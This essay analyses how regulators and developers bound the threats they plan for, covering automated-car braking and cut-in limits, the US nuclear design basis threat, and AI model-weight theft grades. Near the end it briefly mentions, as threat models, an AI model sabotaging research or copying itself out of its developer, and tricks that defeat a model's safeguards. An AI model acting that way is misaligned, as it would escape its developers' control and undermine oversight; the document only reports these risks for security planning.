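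Once there are many automated cars, the choice of exceedance rate matters more than any of this. At a 1 per cent chance per hour, a thousand cars driving ten hours a day would have about 100 encounters beyond the limit every day. Most would not end in a crash, because cars often keep more than the minimum gap and can usually brake harder than the minimum. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents in human driving at about one per million hours. To match that, no more than 1 in 10,000 of these encounters could be fatal, even if automated cars had no other fatal accidents. They also think the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer than people, which would allow only 1 in 10 million.

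De Gelder and Op den Camp say that a large fleet may need a threshold much lower than 1 per cent, and that they used 1 per cent as an illustration because 63 hours of recordings couldn't support a stricter one. As a rule of thumb, an analyst needs about $1/\epsilon$ hours of recordings to estimate a limit that drivers exceed $\epsilon$ times an hour, so a limit exceeded once per million hours requires a million hours of driving. Even then, there is a 37 per cent chance that the recordings contain no event beyond the limit.

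### The Japanese method for a cut-in

A limit is harder to set for a cut-in, in which a car from the next lane pulls in front, than for braking, because the danger depends on several quantities at once. A car that pulls in 15 metres ahead is harmless if it is going faster than the car behind it and dangerous if it is going much slower. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association describes a method for setting the limit in the fourth version of its framework, from March 2026, and credits a 2022 study by Nakamura and colleagues.

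The method begins with a list of situations that doesn't depend on recordings. The association combines types of road, movements of the automated car, and positions and movements of other vehicles, and arrives at 58 combinations. A cut-in on a stretch of motorway without junctions is number 4. Its reason for starting this way is that a list built only from recordings can be no more complete than the recordings. Traffic data then supply the numbers:

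1. Instrumented cars and fixed cameras record traffic, and engineers convert each vehicle's path into distances along and across the road.
2. The engineers pick out the cut-ins. The other car must be slower than the car behind it, no more than 100 metres ahead, and must cross from the next lane in one continuous sideways movement, with no other vehicle between the two.
3. They describe each cut-in by the speeds of both cars and the distance between them at the start, and by the other car's greatest sideways speed.
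4. They check which of these quantities depend on one another. In the Japanese data, the largest speed difference depends on the speed of the car behind, and speed difference is correlated with distance. Sideways speed has little to do with the rest.
5. They estimate a joint distribution for speed difference and distance, then multiply it by the separate distribution for sideways speed. This shows how often each combination occurs.
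6. They count a combination as reasonably foreseeable if its probability is above a threshold.

The fourth step can change the answer greatly. Suppose that 1 cut-in in 100 has a dangerously large speed difference and 1 in 100 has a dangerously short distance. If the two are independent, 1 in 10,000 has both. If the same careless drivers cause both, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100, and if slower drivers wait for a longer gap, it could be close to zero. De Gelder and Op den Camp report that Nakamura and colleagues assumed that the quantities were independent and that each distribution had a particular shape and fixed end points. The 2026 framework credits the same study but uses the joint distribution, which is the safer choice.

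The sixth step determines how much danger the method leaves out. The association says the threshold should rest on considerations such as social acceptability, and its account of the method gives no figure. With enough recordings, analysts could learn that a certain kind of cut-in happens once in a million hours, but they couldn't determine from the recordings whether a manufacturer may ignore it.

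Calling a rare traffic event "unforeseeable" means deciding that the manufacturer need not prepare for it, even though someone who has measured that it happens once in a million hours can foresee it. This is a judgement about what is fair to require, but the word makes it sound like a fact about traffic. The judgement may be reasonable, but the public can only examine it if someone states how often the event happens.

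### What a competent driver could prevent

Under the UN's safety principle, automated vehicles must not cause deaths or injuries in accidents that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association treats foreseeability and preventability as independent conditions, which gives four groups of events.

| | Preventable | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | The car must avoid the accident | The car must reduce the harm |
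| **Unforeseeable** | Manufacturers collect such cases and improve the system | Society covers the loss through insurance and similar measures |

The safety evaluation covers only events that are both foreseeable and preventable. The association leaves the rest to best efforts, so lowering the limit on what is foreseeable also makes the test easier to pass, and a trade body has an obvious interest in where that limit is set. The most awkward cases are those that are preventable but unforeseeable. If an attentive human would have avoided a crash, the victim's family is unlikely to accept as an excuse that nobody had recorded a similar one before.

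To decide whether a collision was preventable, the association asks whether a "competent and careful" human driver could have avoided it by braking. It leaves out swerving, which may endanger other people. Four main numbers define the benchmark driver.

| Stage | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Judging that the situation is dangerous | 0.4 s | simulator tests with 20 ordinary drivers |
| Delay from that judgement to braking | 0.75 s | the figure Japanese police and courts use |
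| Reaching full braking | 0.6 s | emergency stops by trained drivers |
| Hardest braking | 0.774 G (7.6 m/s²) | emergency stops by trained drivers |

In a cut-in, the benchmark driver first has to notice that the other car is changing lanes. Cars typically wander within their lanes by 0.75 metres from side to side, so this driver treats a drift of up to 0.375 metres as normal and anything beyond it as a cut-in. The 0.4 seconds start when the car drifts past that limit.

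Several of these choices make the benchmark better than an average driver. In the simulator, people took about 0.8 seconds to judge the danger the first time a car cut in and about 0.4 seconds the second time, when they were partly expecting it. The association uses the shorter time. The braking figure comes from a 2001 Japanese study of emergency stops, in which 67 ordinary drivers reached 0.689 G and 183 drivers with safety training reached 0.774 G. The association uses the trained drivers' result. It argues that real drivers are often distracted or hesitant, so a machine that always performs like an alert, trained person will reduce accidents.

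The difference between the two groups of drivers can decide whether a crash counts as preventable. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is two seconds (60 metres) behind another when the lead car brakes at 1.0 G. The benchmark driver needs a gap of about 57 metres and stops in time. A driver who reacts equally fast but brakes at 0.689 G needs about 64 metres and crashes. The following time and the lead car's braking come from the association's own test for a decelerating lead car, but the example leaves out the automatic emergency braking that the association adds to its driver model. The Japanese manufacturers therefore assume almost the same lead-car braking as the German rule, and much harder braking than the Dutch recordings would suggest.

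De Gelder and Op den Camp count a collision as preventable if a simulated driver avoids it in more than half the runs. The driver's reaction time varies from run to run, averaging 0.92 seconds, and the driver brakes at no more than 6 m/s². For example, when the vehicle ahead loses 85 per cent of its speed at an average of 5 m/s², the collision is preventable at a starting speed of 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s.

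Their simulated driver also crashes more often than any skilled and attentive person would. It hit the vehicle ahead in 0.078 per cent of all simulated braking events, which at 20.6 such events an hour is one collision every 62 hours. The driver model may be too crude, or the density estimate may produce hard braking too often. The researchers say the simulation needs to be more realistic before anyone uses it to judge a real vehicle.

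The way engineers simplify recorded events also affects the results. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, ran four driver models through events that drones had filmed on German motorways. They simulated each event with the recorded movements and again with the movements reduced to a few numbers. One reduced version was close to the UN lane-keeping rule, which describes a braking car by its starting speed, final speed and average deceleration. This simplification significantly changed which events the simulated drivers failed, and the size of the change depended on the type of event, the driver model and the pass mark. Other simplifications gave results closer to those from the recorded movements. Two laboratories with the same recordings and benchmark driver could therefore disagree about whether a collision was preventable if they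 simplified the events differently.

### Other countries and changing drivers

A limit from one country's roads may not suit another's. In *Logical Scenarios Parameterization for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zlocki, Konig and colleagues (2022) compared braking and cut-ins on Japanese and German motorways. Times to collision (how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed) overlapped significantly between the countries. But drivers left different time gaps to the vehicle ahead, and the researchers conclude that safety assessments need tailoring to each region. A Japanese survey report, *Comparison of Japanese and German data for internationally harmonized automated driving safety* (2022), discusses which parts of a standard should be the same everywhere and which should vary. One sensible division would be to agree internationally on the method and the accepted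 exceedance rate, and to set the limits from local recordings.

Differences within a country can matter as much as differences between countries. The Dutch drivers followed one route, in daylight and good weather. De Gelder and Op den Camp warn that applying the results under substantially different conditions requires further arguments that the data still fit. At night in the rain, drivers may brake more gently because the road is slippery, or brake later because they see the obstacle later, and the recordings can't show which effect is larger.

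Automated cars may also change the traffic around them. The recordings show people driving mostly around other people, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that old recordings can't fully test a driving system, because other drivers react to what it does. They make the same objection to simulators. A simulator might predict one driving program's accident rate almost perfectly, but a new program might occasionally do something odd that confuses people nearby. If the simulator doesn't include that confusion, its accuracy with the old program doesn't show that it can predict the new program's accident rate.

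The bound itself can cause such a change. A car that leaves a 71-metre gap invites other drivers to pull into it, and each one that does so shortens the gap at once. The Dutch recordings contain 4.7 cut-ins an hour, but that rate reflects the gaps those twenty drivers chose to leave. A more cautious car would probably meet more cut-ins, and perhaps closer ones, if drivers learn that it always gives way. (Someone who exploits this on purpose is starting to behave like an adversary. Records of how people use AI models have a similar weakness, because a new model changes what people try.)

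Engineers can record traffic again once automated cars are common, to capture how drivers respond to the cars then on the road. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that any change to a car's driving software could alter those responses, and manufacturers may update the software long before anyone has recorded a million hours.

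## Past attacks and the design basis threat in nuclear security

Intelligence about plans to attack nuclear power plants is scarce, so analysts have to rely mainly on past terrorist attacks against other targets. Even a long period without an attack on a nuclear plant would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If terrorists attacked a country's plants once every ten years on average, there would still be an 8 per cent chance of 25 years without an attack. That calculation also assumes a steady rate, but a terrorist group can change how often it attacks at any time.

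Regulators set a limit on the attackers that a protected site must be able to withstand. They describe these attackers in an official document called a design basis threat. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes one for commercial power plants, and the companies that run the plants must provide guards and barriers to match. It covers the number of attackers, their training, weapons and tactics, the size of a vehicle bomb, an assault from the water and help from an insider.

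The design basis threat is smaller than the largest possible attack. Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes it as the threat that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thinks plants must be ready for to give the public "adequate protection". The NRC's web page *Threat Assessment* calls it a "reasonable hypothetical threat".

The public can read only a general version of the design basis threat, which in 2006 described "several" well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons. NRC keeps the exact numbers secret because a group that knew how many attackers the guards had prepared for could bring more. GAO wrote two versions of its audit so that only cleared readers would see the numbers. But this secrecy conflicts with Kerckhoffs' principle, because a leak would take a long time to fix. When NRC last raised the number of attackers, in 2003, it gave plants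 18 months to adapt.

Other countries use the same idea. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues guidance to governments, describes a process in two stages. According to IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*, national authorities first collect intelligence, public information and records of past incidents. They judge how credible the information is, identify possible adversaries and what those adversaries can do, and ask whether each ability matters for the targets in question. From this national assessment they develop design basis threats for particular facilities or materials, and site operators use those to write attack scenarios and design their defences. (Authorities can also skip the second stage and simply prescribe the security measures.)

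After assessing what attackers could do, a government must make a policy choice about how much of that a site operator should handle and how much to leave to the police and the army. A longer guide, the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, therefore discusses threats beyond the design basis threat as well as those within it. In the United States, the assessment and the policy choice have been hard to keep apart.

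### How NRC screens what attackers have done

NRC has had a design basis threat since the late 1970s. Its threat staff read reports from the intelligence agencies, and in 1999 they began developing a standard set of questions to make their recommendations more consistent. They apply these to each adversary characteristic, meaning a single item such as a type of weapon or the number of attackers. GAO describes the steps:

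1. Staff drop any characteristic that is already in the design basis threat, or that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group.
2. They ask who has shown the ability, and distinguish groups that operate internationally or in the United States from groups that operate only in other countries.
3. They ask where. An attack in a stable country is more relevant than one in a civil war, because people plotting in the United States would find it harder to stay hidden and get supplies.
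4. They ask how often groups have shown the ability, and whether others could buy what it requires on the open or black market.
5. They ask what the target was, and how and why the group attacked it. Some targets are guarded about as well as a nuclear plant. Others are not, such as the Moscow theatre that Chechen rebels seized in October 2002.
6. They consult other agencies where necessary and decide whether to recommend the characteristic to NRC's commissioners, who vote on it.

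Each question is sensible, but together they leave few attacks to learn from. Hardly any group active in a stable country has stormed a heavily guarded site. Staff therefore have to decide how much weight to give attacks abroad or on lightly guarded targets, and two careful analysts could recommend different bounds from the same reports.

The questions also give more weight to abilities that somebody has already shown. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the design basis threat only after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle's intrusion onto the grounds of a nuclear plant the same year. A truck bomb had destroyed the US Marine barracks in Beirut ten years earlier, but under the third question staff would have had a reason to discount that attack, because Lebanon was in a civil war.

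Attackers' past choices also depended on what they believed about the defences. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, recounts that al Qaeda considered hitting a nuclear plant near New York on 11 September 2001. Its operatives decided against it partly because they wrongly thought the airspace was protected. An analyst counting attacks on nuclear plants would record none for that day, partly because the operatives made a mistake that the next group might not make.

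### The 2003 revision

In April 2003, the NRC revised the design basis threat in response to the September 11 attacks. The table, based on GAO's account, shows the staff's reasoning on the threat's main characteristics and what became of each.

| Characteristic | Staff's reasoning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Within the range of most known terrorist cells | Commissioners accepted the staff's number |
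| Vehicle bomb | Sizes of bombs in past attacks | Larger than before, but staff cut their draft figure after hearing from industry |
| Attack by water | Past waterborne bombs, and what boats near plants can carry | Included |
| Weapons | Which weapons terrorists use and can get | Staff dropped some after hearing from industry; commissioners removed two more |
| Weight each attacker carries | Professional judgement about load against speed | Commissioners reduced it |
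| Help from an insider | Could be passive or active | Included, with credit for vetting and monitoring employees |
| Entry by air | Terrorists had made little use of it against fixed sites | Left out |

The number of attackers comes closest to the traffic engineers' method of taking a limit from a distribution. But the phrase "within the range of most known cells" leaves open how near the top of the range the number lies, and "most" means that some known cells fall outside it. Staff rejected a larger number because they thought a larger group would be more likely to get caught before it could attack. This is plausible for groups in the United States, though the same argument would have applied to the September 11 hijackers, who were not caught in time. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had nothing to contradict NRC's interpretation, but that the size of a possible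 attack was uncertain.

Analysts disagree about how to count even the best-documented case, September 11. When NRC later put the revision into its public regulations, some members of the public objected that plants did not have to withstand 19 attackers, the number who took part that day. In response, NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) cites a US government report that described four separate but coordinated hijackings, and an FBI report that counted one act by four coordinated teams. Analysts can therefore count the attackers as one group of 19 or as four groups of four or five. NRC staff also reasoned that several cells working together would not necessarily all go to the same plant. That is true, but it concerns how likely such an attack is, and a group that had 19 people and wanted a meltdown could still send all of them to one plant.

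Staff had better data on vehicle bombs because investigators can estimate the size of an explosion. The largest vehicle bomb in the United States, at Oklahoma City in 1995, was equivalent to 4,800 pounds (2.2 tonnes) of TNT. One of the largest anywhere hit a US military residence in Saudi Arabia in 1996. Officials told GAO that most vehicle bombs in terrorist attacks had been smaller than the one in the revised design basis threat, so some had been at least as large, though the number isn't public.

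The limit on the size of the boat bomb is better justified. Staff chose a size that would already seriously damage the structure through which a plant draws its cooling water, and judged that a larger bomb would add little. An error in estimating what attackers can bring therefore matters less. Few capability limits have this property. For example, one more attacker than assumed might be enough to get past the guards.

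NRC left two kinds of air attack out of the design basis threat. The staff opposed including attackers who enter by air because terrorists had seldom entered fixed sites that way, a reason that weakens once someone does. Crashing an aircraft into a plant had an obvious precedent by 2003, so the commissioners argued instead that protection against airborne attack was mainly the federal government's job. Lyman notes that NRC has never required plants to defend against jets or drones.

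### How cost and duty moved the bound

In January 2003 the NRC sent its draft to the nuclear industry, other federal agencies and state authorities. It asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably defend against and what the defences would cost. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to the inclusion of a violent insider.

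NEI argued for a smaller vehicle bomb, saying that a bomb as large as NRC proposed was unlikely, that the authorities would probably detect it, and that some plants did not own enough land to put barriers far enough away. Only the first two reasons concern attackers. NRC staff then cut the bomb to the size NEI had proposed. They explained that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft, and that including it would not be reasonable or practical.

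One commissioner wanted to keep the larger bomb in the design basis threat and exempt the plants that lacked the land. This seems the better solution because it would have protected the plants that had room and given NRC a list of the ones that remained exposed. With the smaller bomb, even a plant with plenty of land has no duty to prepare for the larger one.

NEI also supplied cost estimates, which GAO reports. The last column multiplies them by the 65 sites then in operation.

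| Threat | Initial cost per site | Yearly cost per site | All 65 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the disputed weapons | $1 million to $7 million | up to $2 million | $65 million to $455 million, then up to $130 million a year |
| A violent insider | $2 million to $8 million | $5 million | $130 million to $520 million, then $325 million a year |

NEI put the industry's total spending on security improvements between September 2001 and June 2004 at over $1.2 billion, or about $18 million a site. By these estimates, four years of extra staff to guard against a violent insider would have cost more than that total. The estimates come from the industry, which would have had to pay for the staff. Still, the sums are large enough that a regulator could reasonably ask whether the money would save more lives elsewhere.

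Staff kept the violent insider in the design basis threat despite the objection. The commissioners accepted this but added that a plant could make such an insider less likely through background checks, drug tests, psychological evaluations and yearly reviews by supervisors. Their point concerns only how often the threat will arise, because an insider who passes the checks is as dangerous as before.

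Staff dropped several weapons that NEI had opposed, saying that terrorists had rarely used them. They kept one that, by their analysis, terrorists had used extensively around the world since the 1970s, but the commissioners removed it. In all, the commissioners removed two weapons that staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against a US plant. The evidence for both was fairly strong. One had been found in weapons caches inside the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos and was easy to get.

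The document recording the commissioners' decision gave no reason for removing the two weapons, but GAO found several in their written votes. One commissioner thought the weapons were typical of an "enemy of the United States". Another agreed that the threat had grown but wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably be expected to meet it. A third would have kept both weapons and considered defence against one of them affordable.

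The phrase "enemy of the United States" comes from a rule NRC adopted in 1967, before it had any design basis threat. The rule says plants need not protect themselves against attacks by such an enemy, whether a foreign government or some other person. According to NRC officials, the worry at the time was that Cuba might attack a plant in Florida. It made sense to leave defense against such an attack to the armed forces.

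In 2003 NEI argued that certain weapons, and the larger vehicle bomb, were signs of the kind of enemy that the 1967 rule excuses plants from facing. This reading would excuse plants from facing particular equipment, whoever brings it, rather than a particular kind of attacker. But a weapon is no less dangerous to guards because armies usually carry it. NRC did not use the rule to excuse plants from defending against al Qaeda, and said instead that civilian guards could not reasonably be expected to defend against every threat. The commissioners asked NRC's lawyers for a paper on how to decide whether a characteristic is an enemy's. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but GAO found no definition that the commissioners had agreed on.

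GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what is reasonable to expect of private guards, but criticized them for having no explicit criteria for deciding this. For example, they had not said whether cost should count or how much help to expect from the police. GAO recommended that the commissioners write down such criteria, and that NRC have separate offices assess the threat and consult industry.

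The NRC rejected any suggestion that the decisions were arbitrary. It replied that the commissioners were guided by the law and the agency's long experience, that detailed criteria could restrict their judgement too much, and that they had explained their reasons well enough in the voting records. It had consulted industry during the threat analysis to save time after September 11, and had since gone back to finishing its proposals before consulting industry.

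GAO has the stronger argument about the criteria, because its auditors read the votes and found that commissioners had applied different tests to the same weapons. It is less clear whether industry pressure changed the threat analysis itself. NRC officials attributed the staff's changes to further study of the intelligence, but GAO concluded that staff had made changes that industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. Outsiders can't check which account is right because the documents are secret.

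Mixing the two judgements would do harm even if every decision were sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts think a plant could face twelve attackers and commissioners decide that private guards should have to stop eight. If NRC records both figures, the police and the army know that they need a plan for the other four. If it records only the eight, a later reader may mistake that figure for the size of the threat. Commissioners told staff to keep coordinating with other agencies because they recognised that a real attack could exceed the design basis threat. Those agencies could plan much better if they knew by how much, and why NRC had set the design basis threat at that level.

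### A stricter bound from the same intelligence

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has its own design basis threat for sites that hold radioactive material. Terrorists might sabotage some of these sites for the same reason they might sabotage a power plant. The NRC aims for comparable protection at comparable facilities, and the two agencies exchanged information while revising their design basis threats. Comparing the two is useful because the agencies had much of the same evidence.

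DOE and NRC reasoned similarly from records of past attacks. GAO found that DOE had used similar intelligence on terrorist cells to decide how many attackers to assume, and had a similar analysis of past vehicle bombings. Like NRC, DOE officials had trouble finding past attacks that resembled an assault on a fixed, guarded site.

The agencies differed on equipment, with DOE including several weapons and other capabilities that NRC left out, among them some that NRC staff had considered and dropped while drafting. Terrorists' access to a weapon does not depend on which agency regulates the target, so the difference must come mostly from judgements about how much defence to require. GAO noted that the extra weapons would have required power plants to add substantial security measures. DOE also gave its sites until October 2006 to comply, two years later than NRC's deadline of October 2004.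 A regulator can make a stricter requirement easier to meet by allowing more time, but the sites remain exposed in the meantime.

DOE sets a still higher bound on attackers' capabilities for sites that store nuclear weapons or the material for them, because losing a weapon would have far worse consequences. Some AI developers grade the attackers they plan for in a similar way. NRC says comparing its power plants with those sites is unfair. It has a good argument about capability as well as consequences, because thieves have to fight their way in and out, while saboteurs who are willing to die only have to get in. That argument does not explain the gap between NRC's power plants and the DOE sites where the danger is also sabotage.

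### Mock attacks

The NRC tests plants with force-on-force exercises, in which a trained team attacks the site and the guards try to stop it. Both sides carry laser equipment instead of live weapons. The attackers win if they reach a "target set", the smallest group of equipment whose loss would lead to a release of radioactive material. In 2006, each site had an inspection every three years, which usually included three mock attacks over three days.

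These exercises have revealed weaknesses in plant security. Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that by 1998 an earlier NRC programme had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. Mock attackers achieved a simulated meltdown at 27 of the 57. The plants had strengthened their security beforehand, so they would probably have done worse in a surprise attack.

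After 2003, NRC made the tests more frequent and more realistic. By November 2005 it had completed them at 20 of the 65 sites, and it told GAO that plants had generally performed well. Three exercises at a site are still a small sample, because a guard force that would stop only four attacks in five has a 51 per cent chance of stopping all three.

Mock attack exercises can't show whether the design basis threat is high enough, because the NRC limits the mock team to the number of people, the weapons, the explosives and the tactics in that document. If real terrorists could bring a weapon that the commissioners removed from it, the exercises wouldn't test the plant against that weapon.

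During one inspection, GAO saw guards rely too heavily on the design basis threat's limit on the number of attackers. Mock attackers broke through the outer fence, and some guards held protected positions covering the gap. Once the guards had accounted for as many attackers as the design basis threat contains, they left those positions and moved inside. This made sense in the exercise because no more attackers could come, but in a real attack one more person could have walked through the gap.

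Some or all of the attackers entered the protected area in each of that site's three exercises. In two, they reached their targets, but it was unclear whether guards had already "killed" them on the way, and NRC could not confirm that the plant's strategy had worked. Over the next six months, the owner spent another $37 million to add raised guard posts and cameras and demolish buildings that attackers could hide behind. That was twice what an average site had spent on security improvements between September 2001 and mid-2004. The site passed a second inspection.

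Other features of the exercises may have made guards look better than they were. Sites knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and attacks tended to begin soon after the agreed start time. At one site, an employee's gestures during a safety check could have revealed that evening's targets. Exercises also ended as soon as guards stopped the attackers, so the inner defences of a plant with strong outer ones might never be tested.

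The NRC had approved an option that partly tests the limit set by the design basis threat. Plants that clearly defeated the first two mock attacks could volunteer to face a third that exceeded that threat. The results would show how quickly a defence fails beyond the limit. A plant that can handle two extra attackers is much better protected than one that fails against a single extra attacker, yet both pass the ordinary test. But the plants most likely to volunteer are those that expect to do well.

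### From the 2007 rule to the 2026 proposal

In 2005 Congress ordered the NRC to revise the design basis threat through a public rulemaking and to consider 12 factors, including the September 11 attacks, large coordinated teams and threats from the air. The NRC received 919 comments. The resulting rule, the NRC's *Design Basis Threat*, requires plants to prepare for several coordinated groups entering at different points, attackers who are willing to die, bombs carried by boat and cyberattacks. Plants must also prepare for attackers who combine a vehicle bomb with an assault.

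The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a California campaign group, had asked NRC to go further, with a threat that covered the abilities shown on September 11 with a margin of safety, and shields around reactors that could stop a jumbo jet. NRC again left air defence to other federal bodies, though it noted in a 2007 news release that plants must be able to limit the effects of large fires and explosions. The rule describes its attackers as those "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend". After four years, NRC was therefore still treating the threat to plants and the threat guards must defend against as the same thing.

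In May 2025 President Trump ordered NRC to revise its reactor security requirements to reduce unnecessary burdens and "be responsive to credible risks". In June 2026 NRC proposed changes that it estimates would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of the savings going to industry (NRC 2026). The estimate also covers changes in other areas, such as drug testing and the handling of secret documents, so it overstates what the security changes alone would save.

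NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the old rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. In its news release, NRC (2026) describes replacing prescribed measures with performance standards and focusing on "credible risks". Neither the release nor the president's instruction gives a threshold for how likely an attack must be before the risk counts as credible. As with "reasonable" in 2003, two officials could therefore agree completely on what terrorists can do and still disagree about which attacks are credible.

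NRC's proposal appears to leave the attackers in the design basis threat unchanged. In explaining the proposal, NRC repeatedly says that power plants must still protect against the threat "as stated in § 73.1", but that regulation describes the threat only in general terms. The 2007 rule put details such as specific weapons in secret documents, which NRC may revise without a new rule as long as the changes fit the public wording. An outsider therefore can't tell from the proposal whether those details will change.

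The proposal does change what plants have to do about the threat, and which sites have to face it:

| Requirement | Now | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Armed responders at a power plant | at least 10 | no fixed minimum; outside forces such as the police could fill the role |
| Tactical drills | four a year | two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full mock attack | once a year | once every three years |
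| Separate stores of spent fuel in dry casks, under a reactor owner's general licence | must protect against the design basis threat | may switch to rules without that requirement |

Plants would still hold at least one full mock attack a year, and a plant would need NRC's approval before relying entirely on outside forces. NRC argues that training programmes are now mature and that fuel in dry casks poses a much smaller danger than a working reactor.

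For some new reactors, the design basis threat would become more important. The owner would analyse whether attackers with the abilities it describes could cause a release of radioactive material above set dose limits. If they could not, even with no guards, alarms or operators to stop them, the plant would be exempt from most of the main security rule, including the requirement for an armed response. Some new designs may deserve this exemption, but it would make underestimating the attackers more serious. That mistake leaves a conventional plant with too few guards or the wrong barriers, but it could leave an exempt plant with no armed guards at all.

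The Union of Concerned Scientists strongly opposes the proposal. In the group's statement, *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman says the proposal's clear aim is to save reactor owners money. The group's most serious charge is that guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that release more radiation than the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC would replace the present goal of preventing serious damage to the reactor core with a limit on the radiation dose outside the plant. The NRC says existing plants would comply by continuing to prevent core damage, but that is one way to meet the new standard, and the group objects to the minimum the standard would allow.

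The Union of Concerned Scientists also warns that local police have other priorities, could arrive late, and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. The exercises that GAO described in 2006 did not directly test how outside agencies would respond, so a plant that replaced its own guards with police would be relying on a part of the defence for which there was much less evidence. The group does welcome one change, stronger protection against theft of certain reactor fuels that terrorists might use in a weapon.

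The public comment period closed on 27 July 2026, and the NRC does not appear to have issued a final security rule by early December. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported on 28 October that the NRC had completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the president's order, but that rule concerned test data from government reactor projects.

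## Records of real users and attackers, and the attackers AI developers plan for

The NRC keeps the size of its assumed attacking force secret, but AI security analysts publish theirs. They worry mainly about the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, divides the operations that might steal weights into five grades, called operational capacity (OC) categories. The table gives the rough upper limit of each.

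| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | one, with limited expertise | several days | $1,000 | none |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | one, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 | personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | ten experienced professionals | several months | $1 million | major infrastructure; insiders have access instead |
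| OC4: ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | access built up over decades |

Each grade has a matching security level (SL), so an SL3 system can probably stop an OC3 operation. RAND's latest extension of the work, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the grades unchanged and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

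RAND knowingly combined skill, money, staff and access into a single scale, which fits insiders badly. A disgruntled researcher may have no hacking skill but already has access. RAND put insiders in OC3 because robust protection against them takes about as much investment as protection against a criminal group. But the two sets of measures overlap only in part, so a company that could stop ten professional hackers can't assume that it could stop one of its own senior staff.

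"Probably" also applies to a single operation. If a system stops nine operations in ten and faces ten a year, the chance that at least one succeeds in a year is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though that total covers all their targets.

A non-profit task force has begun to work out what it would take to stop OC5. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes a company that is close to fully automating AI research and that a rival state would have strong reasons to rob or sabotage. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a distinct kind of insider, but it does not yet include measures specific to such models.

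One measure in the draft physically limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored. It depends less than most measures on guessing the attacker's skill. In a made-up example, a thief would need 1,000 days to move one terabyte of weights through a link that carries one gigabyte a day.

A research idea, however, may be short enough to explain in a brief conversation. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even OC1 attackers could get such ideas in several ways, including through exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These methods rely mainly on the defender's mistakes, so an attacker's limited skill gives little protection against them.

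### The attackers companies plan for

An AI developer has to assume some limit on the abilities of both people who misuse a model through ordinary access and people who steal it. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version). Anthropic's fullest list of potential thieves comes from an earlier version of its policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

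| Developer | People who might misuse the model | People who might steal it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | people with basic technical training making known weapons; well-funded teams making new ones | hacktivists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, untargeted state campaigns |
| OpenAI | novices making known weapons; experts making new ones | lists kinds of security control instead of kinds of thief |
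| Google DeepMind | people with limited resources making weapons | SL2 for models that help with weapons or cyberattacks; SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research |
| Meta | state and non-state groups, of low and high skill | not specified in its risk thresholds |

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which all of these companies except Meta have signed, requires signatories to say which attackers their security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others the company expects. Each company therefore largely decides for itself whether to plan for attackers who work for states.

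Anthropic's current protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, or state attackers who use new techniques against a chosen target. Before May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated" ones working for a state. It gave two reasons for widening the exclusion. First, in the weapons scenarios that concerned it, large numbers of people get access to an unguarded model. This is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft, and few employees could carry out the theft anyway. Second, in its scenarios about automated AI research, the danger is mostly that the model sabotages the company from inside.

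The first reason is weaker than it looks, because one thief who posts the weights online gives everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic could still be right that a trick is the more likely route. But it relaxed the bound in the same month that it first used these protections, which its report on Claude Opus 4 describes. Changing a requirement just before having to meet it invites suspicion, even if the reasoning is sound.

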